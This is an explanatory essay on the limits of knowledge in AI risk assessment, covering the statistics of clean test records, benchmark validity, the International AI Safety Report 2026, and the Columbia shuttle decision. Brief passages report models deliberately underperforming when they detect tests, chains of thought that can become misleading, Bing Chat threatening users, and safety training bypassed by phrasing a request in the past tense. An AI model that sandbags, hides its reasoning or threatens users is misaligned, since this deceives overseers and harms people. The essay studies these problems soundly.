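# Limits of scientific and technical knowledge about AI systems and how to document them

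## Risk, uncertainty and the documents that record them

A knowledge limit of an AI system is anything relevant to the system's risk that its assessors do not know, cannot measure or have not checked, and every system has such limits. AI developers test their models before release and publish documents about the results. Executives, regulators and customers rely on those documents to decide whether to release, permit or buy a model. Most of these readers cannot repeat the tests, so they know little about the limits beyond what the developer wrote down, and they can easily misread an omission. *Framing Risk* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that an inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

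### Risk assessment

A risk assessment estimates what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, to support a decision. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) expresses it as a list of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shortcut of multiplying probability by damage, because the product can make a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance.

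Kaplan and Garrick also held that risk depends on the observer. Their example is a Los Angeles case in which somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in for his mail, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. For this reason, they counted simply being aware of a danger as one of the safeguards against it, which is a fair argument for recording what an assessment has not covered.

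Most public work on AI does not provide a full list of triplets. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published risk estimates largely stop at measuring what models can do. A score on a chemistry test, for example, is an input to a risk estimate, but it doesn't measure harm or likelihood, or show who would misuse the model and how.

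### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of limit

Aleatory uncertainty is variation due to chance, which remains even when the process is well understood. Language models have it by design, since they normally choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next, and even someone who knew the exact probability of each could not be sure which would come next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. They found many prompts with a probability above zero but below 1%, including prompts that the model refused on most runs.

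Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. A tester who has run one prompt twenty times and seen twenty refusals does not know whether the prompt's elicitation probability is zero, 1% or even 10%. Another thousand runs would narrow the range considerably.

According to *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is unambiguous only within a particular model of analysis, and what is aleatory in one model may be epistemic in another. For instance, the randomness in a chatbot's answers comes from a number generator, and an analyst who knew the generator's state could in principle predict the answer. Nobody assessing a chatbot in public use has that information, so for them the variation is aleatory.

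Keeping the two kinds of uncertainty apart lets a decision-maker pay for more evidence only where it would help. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving a range as one way to show epistemic uncertainty, along with a rating of the strength of the knowledge behind it. For example, an assessor might put the chance that a model produces false information at between 25% and 50%, because a single figure of 40% would hide how little the assessor knows. Evaluators often don't follow this advice. When Wilson and colleagues reviewed fairness evaluations of AI hiring tools, they found that researchers had reported results with no estimate of variability 75% of the time.

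Some gaps in knowledge about AI systems exist because nobody has yet applied an available method. For example, a developer may have a good test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests in English but may never have run it in Swahili, and running it would address the gap. Present methods cannot close other gaps, either because no agreed method exists or because the test would need to be impossibly large. An assessor then usually measures a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one of interest, and the uncertainty is then about how well the proxy represents that quantity.

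The hardest limits to record are the things nobody has thought of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear accidents, said they would never trust its list of scenarios, however careful the work, because any list is finite and reality is not. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that such lists are incomplete but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, since an assessment of any alternative would be incomplete too. They proposed adding a scenario called "other" to every list and asking what probability to assign it. At least one piece of evidence is always available, which is that none of the unlisted scenarios has happened yet, or it would be on the list. This evidence is much weaker for an AI model released last month than for an industry with decades of operating experience.

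### Why trained networks are hard to assess

Engineers who build bridges or engines have reasons besides testing to be confident in their designs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists some of them: design methods based on well-understood theory, small steps from one trusted design to the next, and deliberate over-engineering, so that a part that survives extreme stress will very probably survive ordinary stress. Much of this already doesn't apply to conventional software, because a program can respond quite differently to two nearly identical inputs and has no obvious equivalent of a heavier load.

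Developers choose a large language model's architecture, training procedure and data, but they do not write its behaviour. That comes from an optimisation process, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit the training data. Touzet and colleagues describe such models as "grown" and point out that their developers have no blueprint of the internal logic, so a reviewer cannot check each part against a specification. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained models function, had produced only limited results when they wrote.

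The inputs are also open-ended. Unlike a thermostat, which receives only a temperature, a chatbot receives anything that anyone can type. Jones and colleagues estimate that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day. Assessors rely heavily on tests because they have little other evidence, so their assessments depend largely on what it means for a model to pass every test.

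### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a model fails any given test with probability p, and a tester runs n independent tests. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n. The tester sees no failures and wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to look for the value at which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

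(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any failure rate above 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound and the shortcut the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

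For 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to estimate how many failures will occur in use. At a rate of 0.3%, ten million uses would produce an expected 30,000 failures.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in ten million uses |
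|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. People who work in drug safety use the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that it can make side effects nobody observed seem more frequent than they are.

A test record with no failures is useful evidence, but Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that its value depends on how rare the failure is. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would get through all of them without a harmful answer only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. At a true rate of 0.1% the model would pass 59% of the time, and at 0.01% it would pass 95% of the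 time. Larger test sets can provide evidence against lower rates, but the same problem remains for rarer failures. For a test of 100,000 prompts, Kaur puts the boundary at about 1.4 failures per 100,000. For any rate below that, a clean result would less than halve the odds that the model has that rate rather than one half as high.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They found that an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for some time without failing should expect an even chance that it will fail within the same length of time again. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The alternative is to start with strong confidence from some other source, but they insisted that such confidence needs a scientific foundation, which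 "grown" systems tend to lack. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they thought their message still held, but rejected the idea that they had set one numerical limit for all software.

Jones and colleagues offer a partial solution. They sample each prompt many times or compute its elicitation probability, which gives more information than a single pass or fail. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts they have seen to the riskiest that a larger deployment would meet. Their forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse cases. This is useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source.

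### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three requires independent tests. Test writers often generate prompts from templates, and variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together. If 1,000 prompts consist of 100 templates with ten variants each, and all ten variants always behave alike, the tester has in effect run 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. Weaker correlation also loosens the bound considerably. The standard correction, which Kaur applies, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 294 independent ones. The bound rises to roughly 1%, or 100,000 failures in ten million uses. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and prefers to model the correlation directly.

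The rule also requires tests that resemble real use, and no correction factor is available when they don't. A test with no failures limits the failure rate only for prompts like those tested. Kaur shows that if users send a different mix, the result places no upper limit on the failure rate they will meet, because the failures may all occur on kinds of prompts that the test hardly covers. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary traffic. The benchmarks might still be close to what attackers send, as their designers intend, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check. Attackers also search for failures, which random sampling does not imitate, and a model may behave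 differently if it recognises a test (evaluation awareness).

In measurement theory, external validity is the degree to which a result from one setting holds in another, such as real use. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure, and a test can lack it even when its prompts are realistic. Jones and colleagues, for example, needed to know whether a model had given useful instructions for making a dangerous substance. One of their measures, which they acknowledge is a proxy, was whether a particular keyword appeared in the answer. This check is easy to run and repeat, but it would count a warning that contains the keyword as a failure and useful instructions that omit it as a pass.

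Construct validity matters especially for records that show no failures, because the rule of three counts only the failures that somebody noticed. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were whenever a trial finds none. Littlewood and Strigini likewise wrote in 2011 that, as computers made very long software test runs practical, the main doubt shifted towards whether the testing equipment and the procedure for marking each output right or wrong could be trusted.

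### The documents

Assessors of AI systems record their results, and sometimes their limits, in a few types of document.

- A model card is a short description of a single trained model, with its purpose, its performance and advice on responsible use. Mitchell and colleagues introduced the format in 2019, after a preprint the year before, and the later documents grew out of it.
- A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, behaviour, safeguards and known limits. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, compare a model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car before anyone can drive it, and a system card is supposed to cover the car. OpenAI and Anthropic publish them for their main models. No standard fixes the contents, so comparison between companies is difficult.
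- A risk report is a document in which a developer argues how large the risk from its models is and gives the evidence. It has to reach a conclusion about the size of the risk, whereas a system card can stop at the test results.
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues warn that it is no substitute for modelling the risk, because its writers do not set out to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and severity.

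A small omission in any of these documents can prevent readers from calculating an important figure. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examined, reports that in a test on 328 prompts, the model produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. The testers had drawn five responses for each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so they need the rate per response, which nobody outside the company can calculate from the card.

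## What the International AI Safety Report 2026 says is not known

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps in knowledge that affect all general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots). These gaps are much wider than the one in the Claude 2 card, which was a missing figure for one test of one model. The report is probably the closest thing the field has to an agreed list of what nobody knows.

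### Who wrote it and how it marks doubt

The 2026 report is the second edition in a series commissioned by the governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and about 30 of the more than 100 contributing experts wrote the text. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and then an advisory panel, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups commented on a combined version. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the panel. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations.

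The report draws on evidence published before December 2025 and covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition included. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), one reason was to complement a UN scientific panel with a broader remit, whose preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026.

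Most sections of the International AI Safety Report 2026 include a passage on evidence gaps, which describes missing research. An asterisk marks any reference that an AI company published or that has more than half its authors tied to one. Where experts disagree, the report describes the disagreement, sometimes with numbers. For example, it cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median answer was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among skilled generalist forecasters.

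The International AI Safety Report 2026 does not rate the strength of knowledge behind each finding. It expresses confidence with words such as "likely" and "plausible", which its glossary does not define. The asterisks help a little by showing who produced the evidence, but a company's study may be better than an independent one.

### Predicting capabilities before training

Developers can use scaling laws to predict some of a model's results before they train it. Scaling laws are regular relationships between training resources and a model's results on technical measures. They have held across models that differ in size by a factor of a million, but they don't show which skills a model will gain as its results improve. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that models suddenly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree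 about how unpredictable such sudden improvements are.

This gap makes it harder to list the scenarios, which is the first step in a risk assessment. A developer can't plan for a misuse that depends on a skill nobody expects the model to have. The developer may also need stronger security as soon as training ends, before anyone has tested what the model can do. An assessment can also go out of date without further training, because a model may do better when users give it better software or more computing power to work through a problem.

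Events later in 2026 suggest that the gap has not narrowed. The report cites a survey in which experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of the hardest tier. A median forecast should turn out too low about half the time, so one miss doesn't discredit the forecasters, but they were wrong by about four years, and on much harder problems than they had considered. The report also treated four scenarios for 2030 as plausible, ranging from stalled progress to dramatic acceleration, and in mathematics, at least, progress has not stalled.

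### Inferring real behaviour from tests

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a system performs in pre-release tests and how it performs in use. Because of this gap, an assessor cannot turn a test result into a probability of harm.

Part of the problem is that benchmarks may not measure the abilities they are meant to measure, which is a failure of construct validity. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by using a shortcut. The model may also have seen the questions during training, and Bengio and colleagues note that most developers don't track or disclose this contamination.

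Even a sound test may lack external validity. In one experiment, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models, so an assessor using only benchmarks would have missed the change. Testers also can't anticipate every input. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

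The errors run in both directions, so an assessor can't correct for the gap by reducing every score by a standard amount. Tests often overstate how useful a system is, since real work is messier than a benchmark. They can also understate how dangerous it is. A model may fail at a dangerous task because the testers used poor prompts, or because it detected the test and performed below its ability.

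*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies from the previous ten years and collects the known problems with benchmarks. Some arise when people build a benchmark, such as biased data and poor documentation. Others arise when people use it, including contamination, attempts to game the results, and differences in score that may be noise. The review also criticises the habit of testing a text model once and in isolation, when many models now also handle images and interact with people and other software.

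The review is good evidence that benchmarks can fail in many ways and that researchers in several disciplines have noticed. It can't show how common the failures are, because Eriksson and colleagues looked for studies that discuss shortcomings. An assessor still wouldn't know how far to trust a particular score.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study by Ren and colleagues (2024), which found that many benchmarks meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly reflected its general capabilities. A developer could train a more capable model, see its safety score rise and wrongly conclude that it was safer.

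Research published in 2026 has measured parts of the evaluation gap. Kaur, for example, compared benchmark prompts with real queries.

### Explaining behaviour from a model's internals

Assessors can't test every input, and they have no design theory like the one bridge engineers rely on. They would therefore need to understand a model's internals to be confident about how it behaves on the inputs they haven't tested.

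Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. A model spreads each piece of information across many of its adjustable numbers, which makes the part responsible for a behaviour difficult to isolate. Interpretability methods rely on major simplifications and can produce misleading explanations. Mathematical proofs of safety would be stronger evidence, but they assume that the conditions of use match those of the test, and nobody can yet apply them to large models.

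Researchers had made some progress by the time the report came out. In a proof of concept, tools for analysing a language model's internal computation helped evaluators find harmful behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic began to examine its models' internals to study whether the models were aware of their situation. Such methods can provide evidence of a problem much more readily than they can show that there is none, which is usually what someone deciding on a release wants to know.

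People can read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before giving an answer, but these steps are not always a reliable guide to what the model is doing. If developers train a model to write harmless-looking steps, it can learn to write misleading ones.

### Knowing how well safeguards work

To estimate residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, an assessor must know both what a model can do and how much harm its safeguards will prevent. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor users for misuse. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that attacks on these safeguards had become more difficult but still succeeded at a high rate. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The attack success rates that the report plots over time come from AI developers,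 so readers depend on those companies for evidence that safeguards are improving.

Developers often combine several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. How well this works depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose two filters each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get through both (0.1 × 0.1). If the same attacks defeat both filters, 10% get through and the second filter adds nothing. An assessor who knows only the success rate of each filter can't tell whether the share that gets through is closer to 1% or 10%.

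Evidence from real use is scarce. Developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Red teams (groups that look for weaknesses by acting as attackers) often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Kaur noted in 2026 that public data on real attacks is lacking, so outsiders have little to check these results against. Users can remove even a well-tested safeguard from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and run the model where the developer can't see them.

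### Knowing how often harms occur

Bengio and colleagues found that, for most AI risks, systematic data on the frequency and severity of harm remained limited. Assessors therefore can't readily check their estimates against records of past harm, as insurers can with car accidents. For example, researchers have documented many cases of scammers using cloned voices, but these cases can't be used to calculate a rate unless the collection is fairly complete and somebody also counts the uses of voice cloning that caused no harm.

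Even when a count exists, it may not show what caused the harm. The report cites platform data showing that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or approximately 490,000 people, showed signs consistent with a mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, because it doesn't show how many were already ill or how many such people any group as large as ChatGPT's user base would contain. The report found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, although some research suggests that they may amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable.

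New laws may narrow this gap. California's SB 53, for example, has required large developers to report serious incidents since January 2026. These reports will probably reveal new kinds of failure better than they show how often failures happen, because they cover only serious incidents that somebody noticed.

Some things are unknown only to people outside AI companies. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests. They keep much of this private, partly for legitimate reasons such as protecting trade secrets and security. But when a government finds no public evidence of a risk, it often can't tell whether there is none or whether a company has evidence it hasn't published.

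### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve from month to month, but evidence about their risks takes much longer to collect. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may entrench useless or even harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report takes no side between acting early and waiting, and its contributors included people on both sides. Sayash Kapoor and Stephen Casper were among the writers, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser.

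Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue against acting on speculative estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. People often cite these estimates in policy debates. An insurer can justify a probability with records of similar drivers, but there is no record of similar events for AI. Scientists can use physics to estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no comparable theory exists for technological progress and how governments will handle it. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among expert forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, at least 100 times the estimate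 of any forecaster in the lowest quarter.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of rare events can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, and it would take many forecasts for anyone to notice the error from the forecaster's record.

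If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters disagree about only 1% of events. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, their expected scores on those events differ by around 0.01. Averaged over all events, the difference is therefore about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck adds a variance of about 0.1 per event to the scores, so the random error in an average over N events is roughly √(0.1/N). N has to be around 100 million for this error to be well below 0.0001. No forecaster will answer that many questions, so a good record can't rule out that a forecaster habitually overstates rare risks.

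Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government has to justify a burdensome policy to the people it burdens, and it can't do that with a number nobody can explain. They would prefer policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. They also see more value in forecasting milestones, such as benchmark results, because forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Everyone could see, for instance, that the FrontierMath forecast was badly wrong.

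This is a strong argument against using one person's probability to justify an expensive restriction. It is less helpful for deciding what a government should do instead, because a risk that nobody can measure isn't necessarily low, as NIST's guidance warns. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, which is itself a prediction about something unprecedented. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) offers a way to resolve part of the dispute, agreeing that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risks from AI but arguing that analysts can use other tools to describe their uncertainty without asking experts for probabilities.

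Casper and colleagues object to demanding strong evidence before acting, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to study than others. A chatbot insulting a group of people is easier to spot than subtle differences in how it describes them. And AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers. A government that acts only on strong evidence will tend to neglect risks nobody has measured, including those that companies would rather not measure.

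Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible hazard, the email could count against the company in a later lawsuit. A company that never looks for hazards will have no such emails. If regulators insist on strong evidence, it may also face less regulation than a competitor that looked carefully and recorded what it found.

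Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation of AI, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which would produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 measures, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Nine of them only require developers to document something, such as the risks of a new model or how to shut it down.

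The obvious objections are that this would burden developers and could lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to take the most burdensome steps on the list, and that regulation would follow only if the evidence persuaded people it was necessary. The first reply doesn't do much to answer the objection for smaller developers. Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for more evidence on AI with those the tobacco industry once made. Such calls can be a delaying tactic, but many people who make them are sincere.

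In practice, the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Most of the 15 measures would be useful even if the risk of catastrophe turned out to be negligible, which is the test that Narayanan and Kapoor want policies to pass. The dilemma is hardest for irreversible decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a policy with serious drawbacks is a restriction on the open release of AI models. If a government imposes one, researchers and small companies may lose useful tools because of a danger that doesn't exist, but if it waits for proof and the danger is real, nobody will be able to recall the copies already released.

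## Why overlooked uncertainty leads to bad decisions, shown by the shuttle Columbia

Outsiders rarely learn what an AI company's managers knew about a risk when they decided to release a model, so AI cases alone don't clearly show how a gap in knowledge affects a decision. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is much better documented. A piece of insulating foam struck its left wing during launch on 16 January 2003, and Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), a public inquiry, published emails, slides and meeting transcripts from the 16 days in between. These records show that engineers knew about a crucial limit of their analysis and wrote it down, but managers made their decisions as if it did not exist.

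### A model used far outside its test data

NASA staff spotted the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate it. Fragile heat-resistant tiles covered the shuttle's underside, and panels of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon, protected the front edges of the wings. A hole in either could let hot gas into the wing during re-entry.

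For the tiles, the team used Crater, an equation that predicts how deep a piece of debris will penetrate. Engineers developed the original version in 1966 to estimate damage from micrometeoroids, and others adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

In this equation, p is the depth, and L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the part of the debris's speed at right angles to the surface, V* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating, and S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments. The equation gives a depth for debris of any size, even if the experiments didn't cover that size.

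The test projectiles had a volume of at most 3 cubic inches (about 50 cubic centimetres), because nobody believed that anything larger could hit the shuttle. The Board's best estimate of the foam's volume was 1,200 cubic inches (about 20 litres), 400 times that of the largest test projectiles. The team thought at the time that the foam might be 640 times as large as those projectiles.

| Property | Range covered by Crater's tests or validated limits | Foam that struck Columbia |
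|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

The foam's speed, density and proportions were all within the limits, so an analyst who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

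Crater predicted that the foam would have penetrated deeper than the full thickness of the tile, exposing the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this result because the equation did not account for the tile's denser, stronger bottom layer and had overestimated damage in tests with small projectiles. They therefore regarded it as conservative. But an equation that overestimates damage from small debris may underestimate it for a piece 400 times as large. According to the Board, Crater was conservative within its validated limits, but its precision outside them was unknown.

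The analysis of the wing panels was weaker still. It relied on a similar equation that engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice. The equation predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees, and the team had calculated one possible path that would hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that foam would not penetrate at that angle because it is less dense than ice, and nobody analyzed the panels further.

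The foam had hit the panels. An impact test in July 2003 punched a hole, and *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (Spaceflight Now, 2003) gives its dimensions. Spaceflight Now also reproduced the Board's findings that the foam critically damaged the wing's leading edge and that Crater was inadequate for evaluating debris damage.

### How the limit dropped out of the briefings

On 24 January, the team briefed the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support for the flight. One slide covered Crater's test data under the title "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". At the bottom, the engineers wrote "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database", followed by the two volumes, 1,920 and 3 cubic inches. Readers had to work out themselves that the first was 640 times the second.

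The Board published an analysis of this slide by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information. Tufte found that the slide used six levels of hierarchy to organize 11 simple sentences. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone on board. He suggested a better title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

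The briefing took 40 minutes. An hour after it began, Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, summarised it in about three minutes, without the slides, at a meeting of the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight. He called Crater the engineers' official tool and said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where and how it had hit, but he didn't mention the test data. He also said the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether that meant there would be no catastrophic damage and only some tiles to replace, and he agreed. The official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

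Like the managers, the engineers on the Debris Assessment Team concluded that their analysis, though limited, did not show a danger to the flight. But they had stressed the uncertainties to the Mission Evaluation Room, and people who attended the briefing told the Board that the managers had focused on the conclusion rather than the uncertainties.

### Why nobody looked at the wing

Better wording might not have been enough. The engineers knew they could reduce their uncertainty by having the military photograph the wing in orbit, and NASA staff and contractors made three separate requests for pictures. On 22 January, two days before the briefing, NASA asked the Defense Department to prepare to take them, then cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they knew of none, but she never asked the Debris Assessment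 Team.

The engineers then learned that they would get pictures only if they could show a "mandatory need". They couldn't show one without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the pictures to find that out. The Board said NASA had inverted the burden of proof, because the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

The managers were unconcerned for several reasons. A tile specialist they trusted told them that any damage would need only routine maintenance, although he was not an expert on the wing panels. They were also under pressure to build the International Space Station on schedule, and Ham's questions about the foam mostly concerned whether it would delay the next flight. Above all, foam had been hitting shuttles for two decades and they had always come home. After an earlier foam strike, NASA had justified continuing to fly partly by arguing that foam had caused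 no dangerous damage in 112 flights. Ham herself called this rationale "lousy" in an email during Columbia's flight.

Statistics support her. By the rule of three, 112 flights without dangerous foam damage put the 95% upper bound on the risk at about 2.7% per flight, or one flight in 37. The evidence about large pieces was much weaker. The foam that hit Columbia came from the fuel tank's left bipod ramp, and NASA knew of only four earlier flights on which that ramp had shed foam. If each such loss had the same probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of four safe flights would be (1 − p)^4, which falls to 5% when p is 53%. NASA's experience therefore could not rule out a chance above 50% that such a loss would destroy the shuttle.

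Ham gave one more reason, according to notes that the Board obtained, which was that nobody could do anything about the damage even if the pictures showed it. This would have been a good reason if true, since information that can't change a decision doesn't help in making it, but nobody had investigated whether it was true. After the accident, NASA investigated at the Board's request and found that by working around the clock, it could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's crew could have made their supplies last until 15 February.

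The Board considered this rescue challenging but feasible. NASA would have had to confirm the damage before the seventh day of the flight, prepare Atlantis without any problems and expose a second crew to the same danger from foam. The alternative, a repair in orbit with materials on board, was "high risk". Neither plan could have guaranteed the crew's survival, but managers could not consider either while they believed there was no serious damage.

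### The chance that the argument is wrong

The engineers' conclusion depended on their judgement of what Crater could show, but the managers heard it as a plain statement that the shuttle was safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the general form of this mistake. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. The overall probability also has to include the possibility that it isn't:

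P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. The second term, the risk from a flawed argument, is then one in a million. It makes up nearly all of the overall risk, which is about a thousand times the reported figure.

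Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old relied on an inadequate theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out one ingredient's contribution, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which software mixed imperial and metric units. Crater failed because of its model, since the equation did not reliably represent an impact of this size.

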